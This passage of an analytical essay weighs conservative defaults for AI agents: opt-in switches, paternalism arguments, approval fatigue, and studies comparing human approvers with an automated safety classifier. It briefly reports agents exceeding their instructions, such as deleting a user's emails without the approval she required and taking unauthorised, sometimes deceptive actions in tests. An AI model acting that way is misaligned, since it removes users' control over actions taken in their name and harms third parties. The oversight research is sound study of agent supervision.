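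The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns gives this some support, since it suggests that experienced users who stop approving each action keep watching. It doesn't show that beginners would watch badly, because most beginners in the study were approving actions one by one and so had less to interrupt. To find out how beginners would cope without approval prompts, a company would have to give autonomy to a randomly chosen group of new users and compare them with the rest.

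Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript, rated how much the user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert, and judged whether the session had succeeded. Anthropic called a success "verified" only if there was also hard evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.

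| | Novice | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (expert) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

These rates are adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user worked in software. The last two rows matter most for the argument about supervision because they cover what people do after the agent makes a mistake. Novices rescued far fewer of those sessions and gave up on far more.

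However, Claude judged both the user's expertise and the session's outcome from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could therefore make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also counts a session as abandoned only if it failed and produced no code at all, which wastes time but may do no other harm. Novices may well lose more files or send more mistaken emails when an agent acts alone, but the figures don't measure such damage.

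Skill with software is a poor guide to who can supervise an agent. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for people in other occupations. Knowledge of the task made a much larger difference. Anthropic counts a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language as a beginner, and counts an accountant who has never written code as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it breaks one.

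The same may be true of email. The shopkeeper knows his suppliers and would probably spot a wrong reply to one of them sooner than the programmer would. When a feature is opt-in, the people who turn it on tend to be those who are comfortable with settings pages. Some of them can't supervise the agent well, and some people who could are left out. Turning the feature on for everyone would include the people left out, but it would also expose everyone who can't supervise the agent to its mistakes.

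### When firms want people to leave the default

The critics assume that the people who leave a conservative default are the informed ones. They hope a different default would help everyone else, and pensions seem to support this. *When Nudges Fail* (Willis, 2013) reports that automatic enrolment raised participation most among lower-income employees, though Willis cautions that a pension plan isn't the best choice for all of them. Automatic enrolment worked partly because employers, pension providers and most employees gained when more people joined.

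Opt-in had a different result for bank overdrafts. In 2010 American regulators barred banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card payments unless the customer had opted in, a conservative default meant chiefly for people who overdrew often. Within months, at one large bank, 53% of customers who used to overdraw ten or more times a year had opted in, compared with 41% of those who had overdrawn four to nine times and 21% of those who had done so less often.

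Banks had concentrated on the customers who brought in the most fees, phoning them at home, approaching them in branches and repeatedly asking those who declined. Few of these customers seem to have made an informed choice. In a 2012 survey, more than three-quarters of people who had overdrawn said they would rather have a payment refused than pay a $35 fee. Over half of those who had paid one of the fees covered by the rule did not believe they had agreed to the service.

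Willis concludes that a protective default fails when a motivated firm opposes it and can reach consumers, the choice is confusing, and people are unsure what they want. An agent's maker can reach its users whenever they open the product. Few will have settled views on how much of their mailbox an agent should control, and first-time users of Manus and Operator found agents confusing even while using them. Whether the maker has a motive depends on how it charges. A company that charges by usage earns more if agents run longer, whereas one that charges a flat subscription may lose money on its heaviest users.

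A maker that adopted a conservative default only because it was forced to, or to deflect criticism, could respond as the banks did. It could ask users to enable autonomy at every login until they agreed, and target those most likely to give in. The least informed users might then end up with autonomous agents, while those who understood the choice kept the cautious setting.

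## The argument that opt-in is paternalistic

The arguments about unused features and unequal access concern what users lose when an agent is off by default. The charge of paternalism would apply even if they lost nothing. Critics say that a user's mailbox is hers, and that she should decide whether to risk it to save an hour a week. A maker who ships the agent switched off to protect her has already made part of that decision. The idea goes back to the Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* starts from Mill's claim that nobody may forbid another adult to do as he likes with his own life for his own benefit.

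### Three conditions for paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, the American philosopher who wrote that essay, later gave a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002). On his account, one party acts paternalistically towards another when three things are true:

1. It interferes with her liberty or autonomy.
2. It does so without her consent.
3. It does so only because it believes this will improve her welfare or otherwise be good for her.

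An omission can qualify as well as an act, so a maker can't escape the charge by saying that it merely left something off.

An opt-in default usually meets the condition that the maker act without the user's consent. The maker doesn't ask users before setting the feature to off by default. Many don't know about the decision, and Dworkin counts a person who neither agrees nor refuses as not having consented. The exception is a customer who bought the product because it was cautious.

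The motive is harder to establish, and the setting alone can't show that its maker is being paternalistic. A maker may keep autonomy off because the agent is expensive to run, because a story about a wiped mailbox would hurt sales, or because an angry recipient might sue. It is then not acting only for the user's good, even though the user gets the same setting. Dworkin wonders whether "only" is too strict, since a legislature can pass a law for paternalistic reasons even when other reasons would have justified it. Outsiders also rarely know a company's reasons. OpenAI and the press, for instance, gave different reasons for the end of ChatGPT's router.

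Most of the dispute is about interference, which Dworkin calls the trickiest condition. His clear cases are threatening force, lying, withholding information the person has a right to, and imposing requirements on her. Leaving a feature off by default isn't obviously any of these. Dworkin also doubts that rearranging people's options counts as paternalism. Giving someone information, good arguments or an extra incentive is normally an alternative to paternalism, and he asks why rearranging the food in a cafeteria should be any different.

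### One click, a buried menu and no switch

The harder an opt-in default is to change, the more it interferes with the user's liberty. Suppose Alder, the imaginary opt-in assistant, opens with a screen that shows the switch and a sentence about what could go wrong. A user who wants the assistant can turn it on in a second. The maker has hardly limited her liberty and has told her something useful.

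If the switch is five menus down and labeled "advanced delegation", a user is still free to turn it on, but she won't unless she learns that it exists. *Libertarian Paternalism* (Thaler and Sunstein, 2003) discusses a cafeteria that moves its desserts so that diners have to get up again to fetch one. Thaler and Sunstein would accept this because some diners want help resisting dessert, but only as long as the desserts aren't hard to find and nobody is forbidden to have one. The buried switch doesn't meet the first of these conditions.

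Hiding the setting that turns on a feature also comes close to withholding information, if a customer has a right to know what her product can do. That right seems reasonable for a product she pays for, but it is a moral claim, and Dworkin points out that a definition of paternalism that depends on moral claims no longer just describes what happened. Two people could agree on every fact about the menu and still disagree about whether the maker was being paternalistic.

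A maker can also leave the switch out altogether, so that the user can't turn the feature on however well she understands it. The critics' argument is strongest here, but even this isn't a clear case of interference. Dworkin describes a father who doubts one child's skill with money and leaves her share to another child, to use in her interest. She had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say that he interfered with her liberty. Similarly, a customer has no claim to a feature the maker never promised, particularly if a competitor sells it. She has a stronger complaint if the maker removes a feature she paid for and relied on, or if every maker refuses to offer it. In one respect an open refusal is better for her than a buried switch, because she at least knows to look elsewhere.

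### Whether any default is neutral

Thaler and Sunstein think that much opposition to paternalism is mistaken because somebody has to set a default. A cafeteria director who finds that the order of the food influences what people eat still has to choose an order. She could choose the one that is best for the diners, choose at random, or try to make them as fat as possible, and nobody would recommend the last two. An employer likewise has to decide whether to enroll staff who never return the pension form. Thaler and Sunstein argue that non-enrollment is not a law of nature, and that neither rule is more meddlesome, since both affect what employees do.

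For agents, the argument is that a maker who doesn't ask users to choose must ship the agent either on or off. Thaler and Sunstein think a starting point usually looks neutral when it is so familiar that people overlook its effects. Off looks neutral because, until recently, people wrote their own emails. If Thaler and Sunstein are right, critics can't object to opt-in merely because it steers people, since default-on steers them too.

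Thaler and Sunstein use "paternalistic" more loosely than Dworkin does. They apply it to any policy chosen to influence people's choices in a way that makes those people better off, even if the policy interferes with nothing. By that definition, an opt-in default meant to keep users safe is paternalistic, and so is a default-on setting meant to save them time, but neither is wrong for that reason. Dworkin's use of the word is closer to an accusation, but it hardly applies to a feature that users can turn on with a visible switch. The critics' argument needs one definition that covers ordinary opt-in and also makes it objectionable, and neither of these does both.

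The claim that paternalism is unavoidable is also overstated. An essay in Cato Unbound, a libertarian online magazine, rightly complains that "new paternalists" routinely present paternalism as inevitable, and that readers then accept this without asking whether to be paternalistic at all. Some default is unavoidable, but nobody has to choose it for paternalistic reasons. A maker could try to give users whatever they would have picked themselves.

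Sunstein and Thaler reply in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003) that this is harder than it sounds, because people often have no firm preference until somebody has arranged the options. That is probably true of many first-time users of agents, who don't yet know what an agent can do, but it is less true of a programmer who has used one every day for a year.

When a planner can't measure what is good for people, Thaler and Sunstein suggest three substitutes: follow what most people would choose if they had to choose, make everybody choose, or pick the default that the fewest people opt out of. OpenAI made the first kind of argument when it loosened ChatGPT's Health feature on the grounds that most of the feature's users had already done so themselves. Claude Code's old approval prompts do badly by the third standard, because most users had silenced or bypassed them at some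 point.

Both tests have a weakness. As Thaler and Sunstein admit, the majority's choice may depend on the default. And few people change a setting they haven't noticed, so a maker could pass the last test by turning an agent on without telling users.

### When asking is the imposition

*Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) argues that requiring people to choose is often paternalistic. Many people would rather leave decisions about their health or pension to an institution they trust, because they are short of attention or know that they lack information. Insisting that they choose overrides that wish, and Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". Asking people to choose leaves them free only if they can skip the question and accept a default.

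Sunstein (2017), in *Forcing People To Choose Is Paternalistic*, adds that requiring people to choose may itself violate Mill's principle. His example is a taxi driver who asks a passenger going to the airport which route to take. The passenger took the taxi to avoid thinking about routes, so the question imposes what Sunstein calls a "mental tax", though probably a small one.

An agent that asks before every action would be as unbearable as a driver who asks the passenger at every junction. Someone who switches on an assistant has chosen to leave at least the details to it. Cedar, an imaginary assistant, asks for approval before sending or deleting each message, so the user has to decide those details one at a time. The charge of paternalism is therefore more convincing against approval prompts than against leaving a feature off by default, which requires at most one decision.

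Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) offer a way to weigh such burdens in *Regulation for Conservatives*, where they defend "asymmetric paternalism", meaning rules that help people who make mistakes and place very little burden on people who don't. Sunstein and Thaler similarly say that the most cautious forms of their own approach impose only "trivial costs" on anyone who wants to leave the default.

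A rough calculation shows how differently a switch and a stream of prompts perform. Let *p* be the share of users who would make a costly mistake without the protection, *B* the benefit to each of them, and *C* the cost to each of the others. The protection does more good than harm if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose one user in 20 would otherwise let the agent cause a mess that takes two hours to clear up. Preventing it saves an average of six minutes per user. A switch that the other 19 can find and press in ten seconds passes easily. But if Cedar shows 100 prompts a day and each takes five seconds, a careful user spends about 35 hours answering them over 250 working days. That is more than 300 times the average time saved, even if the prompts catch every mistake, so Cedar fails. These numbers are invented, and some losses, such as a deleted folder of family letters, can't be measured in hours.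 But the prompts would have to prevent something very bad to justify a week's work every year.

Many people never look for a switch, as with ChatGPT's old menu of models, so the comparison above is wrong to treat everyone who doesn't need protection as a careful user who will find it and lose only the effort of a click. Opt-in protects people who would turn an agent on when they shouldn't, but it harms people who would leave it off when they should use it, and this second group isn't the careful minority that Camerer and colleagues want to spare. Their test therefore can't settle whether an agent should be off by default unless somebody knows which of the two mistakes is more common and which does more damage.

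### Harm to people other than the user

This argument assumes that the user is risking only what belongs to her. Dworkin begins his essay with Mill's harm principle, which holds that people may interfere with someone's liberty of action only to protect themselves or others from harm. The principle therefore doesn't let a maker protect a user from herself, but it does let the maker limit her agent to protect other people. Such limits aren't paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, because the user's own good isn't the reason for them. Sunstein and Thaler use a separate term, "libertarian benevolence", for defaults that serve vulnerable third parties.

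Even a modest email assistant affects people other than its user. It may write to strangers or change a budget that a whole department uses. It also reads emails from people who never agreed to let an AI read them.

Outsiders also have few ways to protect themselves. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University, explain that an agent currently presents the credentials its user shared with it, so a bank or shop sees only the user and can't refuse a request on the ground that the agent has exceeded its instructions. The brief also cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. The danger to outsiders is therefore more than hypothetical, although the tests don't show how often consumer products do such things.

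A critic can answer that people send foolish emails to strangers every day without having to ask the maker of their email program first. The law can hold the user responsible for what her agent sends, as it does for what she sends herself. This works reasonably well for a message she has read. She has much less control over one she never saw, and the recipient suffers the consequences before anyone works out who is to blame. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, regulators and courts also lack a record that ties a harmful action to the party responsible.

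The harm principle doesn't justify every confirmation prompt, though. Cedar's prompt before sending a message protects the recipient, but its prompt before deleting one of the user's own messages mostly protects the user. Harm to third parties can justify the first prompt but not the second, and certainly not a prompt before the agent archives a newsletter.

### Consent and the seller's interest

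Default-on settings also decide for the user, and they can raise a worse consent problem than opt-in does. A person needs permission to answer someone else's letters in her name, but not to leave them alone. Thaler and Sunstein's point that every default steers people does not account for this difference. Automatic pension enrolment also acts without asking, but the employee still owns the money, whereas a user cannot take back an email that a stranger has already read.

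Many people already feel that companies have added AI to their products without asking them. Dazed's *Not everyone wants to use AI* reports one description of such built-in features as a "consent collapse". It also cites the technology reporter Brian Merchant, who disputes the industry's claim that consumer demand drove the boom, and a 2025 study of deceptive design in how companies such as Google, Adobe and Snapchat deploy AI. These examples concern AI features in general, not agents. The objection is stronger against an agent, because a user can ignore an unwanted summary at the top of a page but may not find out about an unwanted reply until the agent has sent it.

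Smartphones are an example of such a default being corrected late. According to Genasci Smith and colleagues, the first iPhone and Android software left users' data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google limited what apps could take and gave users direct control only after several years, privacy scandals and action by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer regulator.

Whether a default-on agent is paternalistic depends on why the maker switched it on. If the maker believes users will be better off, it is being paternalistic, just as critics say cautious makers are. If it wants more usage, data or sales, it isn't being paternalistic, but it also can't claim to be acting for the user's good. Thaler and Sunstein defend steering people towards their own welfare, so their argument doesn't support a default chosen for revenue.

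Amazon's shopping agents show how the two motives mix. "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, can buy goods from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this expands choice, but argue that Amazon has an incentive to keep shoppers in its app, collect data on purchases from its competitors and steer recommendations towards its advertisers. They also say that Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. They don't show that Amazon has acted on the incentive.

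Competition may not punish a maker whose defaults serve only itself. Sunstein and Thaler accept that a cafeteria with terrible food will lose customers, but say the market leaves its director plenty of freedom when diners have no firm preferences. Users of agents also can't see what they are missing. In an example from the Stanford brief, an AI travel agent books an expensive hotel that belongs to a commercial partner and never mentions the cheaper, better-reviewed ones, so the traveller has no reason to complain or change products.

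Genasci Smith and colleagues want the law to impose a duty of loyalty on companies that build and run consumer agents, as it does on lawyers, starting with fields such as health care and finance. This duty would address the seller's motive but not the missing consent, because a loyal agent could still act before anyone had asked it to. To address consent, they propose that companies get the user's agreement before certain high-stakes actions. They reject a rule that a person must approve everything, which they say would undermine the purpose of having an agent. On prompts like Cedar's, these consumer-protection advocates therefore agree with the critics of conservative defaults.

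### Which conservative defaults the charge fits

Mill's best-known example helps separate reasonable precautions from unreasonable ones. A man is about to walk across a damaged bridge, and the person who sees him can't warn him because they don't share a language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a "soft" paternalist would stop him only to find out whether he knew about the damage, and would let him cross if he did. A "hard" paternalist would sometimes stop him even if he knew.

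A switch that is off by default, with a plain explanation beside it, is paternalistic only in this soft sense, if at all. It delays the user once, until she knows what the agent can do, and then leaves the decision to her. Most defenders of liberty can accept that. A maker who hides the switch never gives her the information that would justify leaving the decision to her. A maker who withholds the feature from competent adults purely for their own good is a hard paternalist, even if this takes away no liberty they already had, and owes them a better reason than that they might regret the choice.

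Approval prompts need a finer distinction because the agent keeps encountering situations that the user may not have anticipated. A prompt before the agent deletes a folder of 4,000 messages gives her information she may not have had when she enabled the agent, but the fiftieth prompt about archiving a newsletter doesn't. If she can't turn off the newsletter prompt, the maker is overriding a decision she made with full knowledge, which is paternalistic. A mandatory prompt before the agent writes to a stranger isn't paternalistic if its real purpose is to protect the stranger.

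Even expert users may not know in advance what risks they are accepting. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount a case from February 2026, when a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, had deleted emails from her inbox. She had told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. She had accepted the risk of bad recommendations, which is much smaller than the risk of unapproved deletions. A maker that can't yet guarantee that its agent will stay within its instructions has a good reason to keep some limits on experienced users too, at least until it can tell them accurately what they are agreeing to.

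## The argument that approval prompts stop being read

Cedar, the imaginary assistant that asks before it sends or deletes a message, protects its user only if she reads its requests. She probably reads them on the first morning, but by the third week she has approved several hundred harmless ones and clicks "allow" almost as soon as the box opens. Psychologists call it habituation when people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. In people who supervise agents, habituation produces approval fatigue.

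Critics of conservative defaults think approval prompts are worse than annoying once users stop reading them. A maker whose agent asks about every action relies on the user to catch the dangerous ones. If she has stopped reading, she still loses time clicking, the dangerous action still goes ahead, and the maker can point out that she approved it. The argument works only if people often approve dangerous actions and repeated prompts are a large part of the reason.

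### Warnings on phones and in browsers

Research on computer warnings predates AI agents, and its results are mixed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues studied the list of permissions that Android phones then showed before installing an app, such as the ability to send text messages. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. In each study, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions. In the laboratory, 42% didn't know permissions existed, and only 3% of the online respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly.

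A fifth of the laboratory participants did use the list as Google intended, and could describe in detail a time when an app's permissions had made them cancel the installation. Felt and colleagues suggest that such people could protect other users by warning them in app reviews. People who use agents have less opportunity to protect each other this way, because each prompt concerns one user's task and other users don't learn that she refused it.

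People take some warnings seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) measured how often Firefox and Chrome users clicked through a security warning to reach the page behind it. The study covered more than 25 million warnings, recorded from users who had agreed to share their data.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty security certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

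Malware and phishing warnings were nearly always correct, whereas certificate warnings often appeared because a harmless site was set up badly. Chrome also repeated its certificate warning on every visit, while Firefox by default remembered that the user had accepted the site. Akhawe and Felt think Chrome's users may therefore have seen more of these warnings and paid less attention to each, though they did not measure repeat visits. Part of the gap may also exist because Chrome refused to open some important sites with faulty certificates, so its figures omit warnings that users might well have obeyed.

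Even in Chrome, some people seem to have read the explanation in the warning. Users continued past 82% of warnings about a certificate from an untrusted issuer but only 57% of warnings about an expired one.

Browser warnings seem to work when they are rare and usually right. A developer using a coding agent, by contrast, may answer dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, nearly all about harmless commands. The prompts are also hard to read. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

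### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The most direct evidence about agents comes from a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions on these commands with those of auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in place of the user.

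The testers and the classifier each judged all 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%), so their miss rates, the shares of dangerous commands they let through, were about 86% and 11%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

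The classifier caught 800 commands that the person missed, and the person caught six that the classifier missed. Blocking every command that either one flagged would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, so the human check added almost nothing to the automated one in this test.

The testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

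Yet about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early also approved it. Fatigue from the session can't explain that, although some testers may have picked up the habit of approving prompts from other tools. Others may not have understood the command or may not have cared what happened in a test environment. If the early figure is a fair guide, showing people fewer prompts would raise the share who reject the command from 5% to about 17%, which is still poor protection. Repetition makes human review worse, but in this study review was already failing most of the time before testers had seen many prompts.

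Even the decline is less certain than it looks, because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start, and Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command.

### Reasons for caution about the 13.6%

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to justify a decision it had already made, so there is reason to want someone else to repeat the test. The artificial setting is a more specific problem, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had none of their own files to lose. A developer has much more reason to stop when a command would erase her own laptop.

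Earlier research suggests that people click through warnings more readily in a study than they would at work. In one laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through a warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. In another, 53% of 57 people clicked past a certificate warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. Developers at work would therefore probably block more than 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they would have to block several times that share to match the classifier's 89%.

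The testers' skills may matter too. Anthropic describes them as professional testers in its text but as "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Someone who tests software for a living may be slower to recognise a dangerous shell command than someone who writes shell commands every day. Willison accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't keep an agent safe, but he points out that the classifier would have let 11% of the harmful actions through.

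Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. A full comparison of two reviewers needs this false-alarm rate as well as the miss rate, because a reviewer can catch every dangerous action by refusing everything. The testers can't have been refusing very much, since their miss rate was 86%.

### People who did better

An independent study found people considerably more alert. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 American residents who did not work in software supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, calendar and travel. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and still allowed 94.1%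 of the necessary actions.

These people had nothing at stake either, so an artificial setting doesn't by itself make people approve everything. Several things probably helped them. The prompts described each action in plain language, including who would receive a message or how much a purchase cost, and 18 prompts are too few to exhaust anyone. More than a third of the prompts concerned overreach, so reading them was often useful. Participants had also just answered questions about which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take, which may have made them more alert.

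Detecting overreach is also different from detecting a clearly dangerous command. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but which is hard to call a mistake. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Yan's results also complicate the idea that people will read prompts properly if there are fewer. Another 35 participants first set a rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule told the assistant to always go ahead, never go ahead, or ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and on average saw 10.9 prompts instead of 18. But they approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group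 that saw every action.

Yan cautions that these percentages are not directly comparable, because the participants' own rules determined which prompts they saw. For instance, someone wary enough to choose "never" for private data got no prompts about it. Setting the rules may also have made people feel that the difficult part was over. A session of 18 actions is too short to test habituation, but showing people fewer prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that they will think harder about the remaining ones.

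Participants reported a similar sense of control whichever arrangement they had, even though the group that wrote rules blocked less overreach. A maker therefore can't treat users' sense of control as evidence that its prompts protect them.

### What an approval rate can reveal

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic article, put the figure at 93%. The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many people approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

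If most commands are safe, the approval rate can't show much about attention. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and someone who never looked would approve 100%. More generally, let *d* be the share of prompts that are dangerous, *m* the reviewer's miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The approval rate is then

(1 − *d*)(1 − *f*) + *dm*

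When *d* is very small, the second term almost disappears, and the approval rate depends nearly entirely on how often the reviewer refuses harmless actions. The rate therefore gives hardly any information about *m*, which is what matters for safety. Measuring *m* requires examples already known to be dangerous, so the tester study is better evidence than the 97% figure.

On the same assumption, Claude Code's users refuse far more prompts than a perfect safety reviewer would. They refuse 30 in every 1,000, of which at most one is dangerous. The other 29 or so must be harmless commands that the user didn't want for another reason, perhaps because the agent had misunderstood the task. Users may still approve many of the other 97% reflexively, but the refusals show that they read some of the prompts.

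Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. Critics can reasonably take this as a sign that people exercise judgement when they see something worth judging. It doesn't follow that they should reject more commands. Users may reject a safe plan because it leaves out a step or takes an approach they dislike, so the comparison is better evidence that plans engage people than of how many dangerous commands they miss.

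### Getting rid of the prompts

Some users turn off prompts for certain commands altogether. In Claude Code they can write an "allow-rule", which lets a certain kind of command run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent run a code formatter, carries little risk. But Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs any program it is given, so a rule that allows Python in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

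Others skip the rules and turn the checks off altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

Other products also let users avoid prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* identifies a remembered "always allow" as the most common way for products to reduce prompts, and rates it the worst for long-term security because every click adds to what the agent may do. A user who clicks it to get through a busy afternoon leaves that permission in place afterward. The consequences can be serious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) counts 80 cases of automatic approval among 290 reports of damaged files.

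These workarounds support the critics better than the approval rate does. If a maker requires a prompt for every command, perhaps believing this is the safest setting, some users will remove every check. Those users might have tolerated five prompts a day about serious matters, but not 200 about everything, so they end up less protected than they would have been under a more relaxed default.

However, some developers use bypass mode because they run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Skipping prompts can be quite reasonable there. Anthropic's figures don't separate these developers from those who were fed up with the prompts.

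### How developers describe their own habits

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked developers and other software practitioners how they deal with permission requests. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then ran a survey that drew 115 responses. Of those respondents, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

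| Practice | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Look harder at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges | 76.6% |
| Look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |
| Read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim requests | 33.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

Most of these people seem to be selective about which prompts they read closely. They hurry past familiar requests and slow down for deletions, which is a sensible way to use limited attention if dangerous requests look different from safe ones. But some dangerous requests look routine. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it also authorises any code inside the script.

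The interviewees described how their attention to approval requests wore down. One had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all much alike. Another found it exhausting to read and approve each one. One interviewee often approved requests without much thought when rushing to meet a deadline.

Even when users read a request and refuse it, the refusal may not have the effect they want. One interviewee refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued in a different way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the earlier refusals. Users often want an agent to look for an alternative after a refusal, but a prompt about one command gives them no way to rule out the whole approach.

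These answers are self-reported and came from volunteers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Salerno and colleagues expect that more than a third have actually become less careful. The 47.7% figure for people who say they read carefully may be too high for the same reason. In Anthropic's test, fewer than one person in seven stopped a clearly dangerous command. Those were different people in a different setting, but some of the survey's self-described careful readers are probably wrong.

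People who review code carefully can still be lax about approval prompts. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely. Reviewing the code can catch mistakes in it, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

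Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of other worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but the survey can't show whether that is the reason. Still, the result makes it harder to believe that makers could get people to read prompts carefully again just by telling them about the risks.

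Salerno and colleagues conclude that makers shouldn't treat repeated approval as a sign of what users prefer, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. This counts against one of the critics' own arguments. When Anthropic explains why it loosened Claude Code's default, it mentions users who clicked "don't ask again". If they clicked because they were tired of being asked, their clicks show that the prompts were hard to live with, not that they wanted an agent to act unsupervised.

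### The people who still read

People who do read every prompt could be worse off without them. Anthropic concedes that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The 22.4% in Salerno and colleagues' survey who prefer to be asked each time may include people like this.

Users who study each command are a good reason to keep approval prompts available but a weaker reason to make them the default, because people that attentive can probably find the setting that brings the prompts back. A maker that removed the setting would take away a protection that works for these users.

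Prompts also give everyone else some protection, since a person who blocks one dangerous command in seven is safer than someone whose agent runs with no check. The trouble is the time they take. In the earlier example, Cedar showed 100 prompts a day, and a careful user spent about 35 hours a year answering them. A user who has stopped reading and clicks within a second still spends about seven hours a year. If she does as well as Anthropic's testers, she gets about a seventh of the protection that a perfect reader would.

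### Why the argument doesn't reach opt-in

Approval fatigue is a good reason not to ask about every action, though critics sometimes present it as a reason to drop conservative defaults altogether. It hardly applies to Alder, the opt-in assistant, because Alder requires only one decision, which is too few to cause fatigue.

Asking a question only once doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it. Most people in the Android study ignored the permission list, even though it appeared only once for each app. But ignoring that list had the opposite result from ignoring Alder's switch. An Android user had to get past the list to install an app, just as a developer has to get past an approval prompt to continue working. The easiest response in both cases is to say yes, so people who aren't reading give permission. Someone who ignores Alder's switch leaves the agent off. She may miss an hour a week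 of help, but the agent won't email a stranger without her seeing the message.

Opt-in keeps this advantage only if the maker doesn't nag users into switching the agent on, as the American banks did with overdrafts.

The evidence about agent prompts also comes only from people whose agents were already running. Claude Code's users had installed a coding agent and given it work, and the people in Anthropic's and Yan's studies were supervising an agent from the start. These studies can help a maker decide how to supervise an agent that someone has asked for, but they can't show whether a shopkeeper's email program should come with one already switched on. Even a maker who found the tester study entirely convincing could remove all of Cedar's prompts and still ship the assistant switched off.

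## Automated review as the default in place of prompts

If Cedar's maker removed its prompts, nobody would check what the assistant sent or deleted. For Claude Code, Anthropic replaced the prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions instead of the user, and most new sessions now start in that mode. Whether that is a better default than prompts depends on how often the classifier is wrong and how carefully the user would have checked.

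### From preview to default

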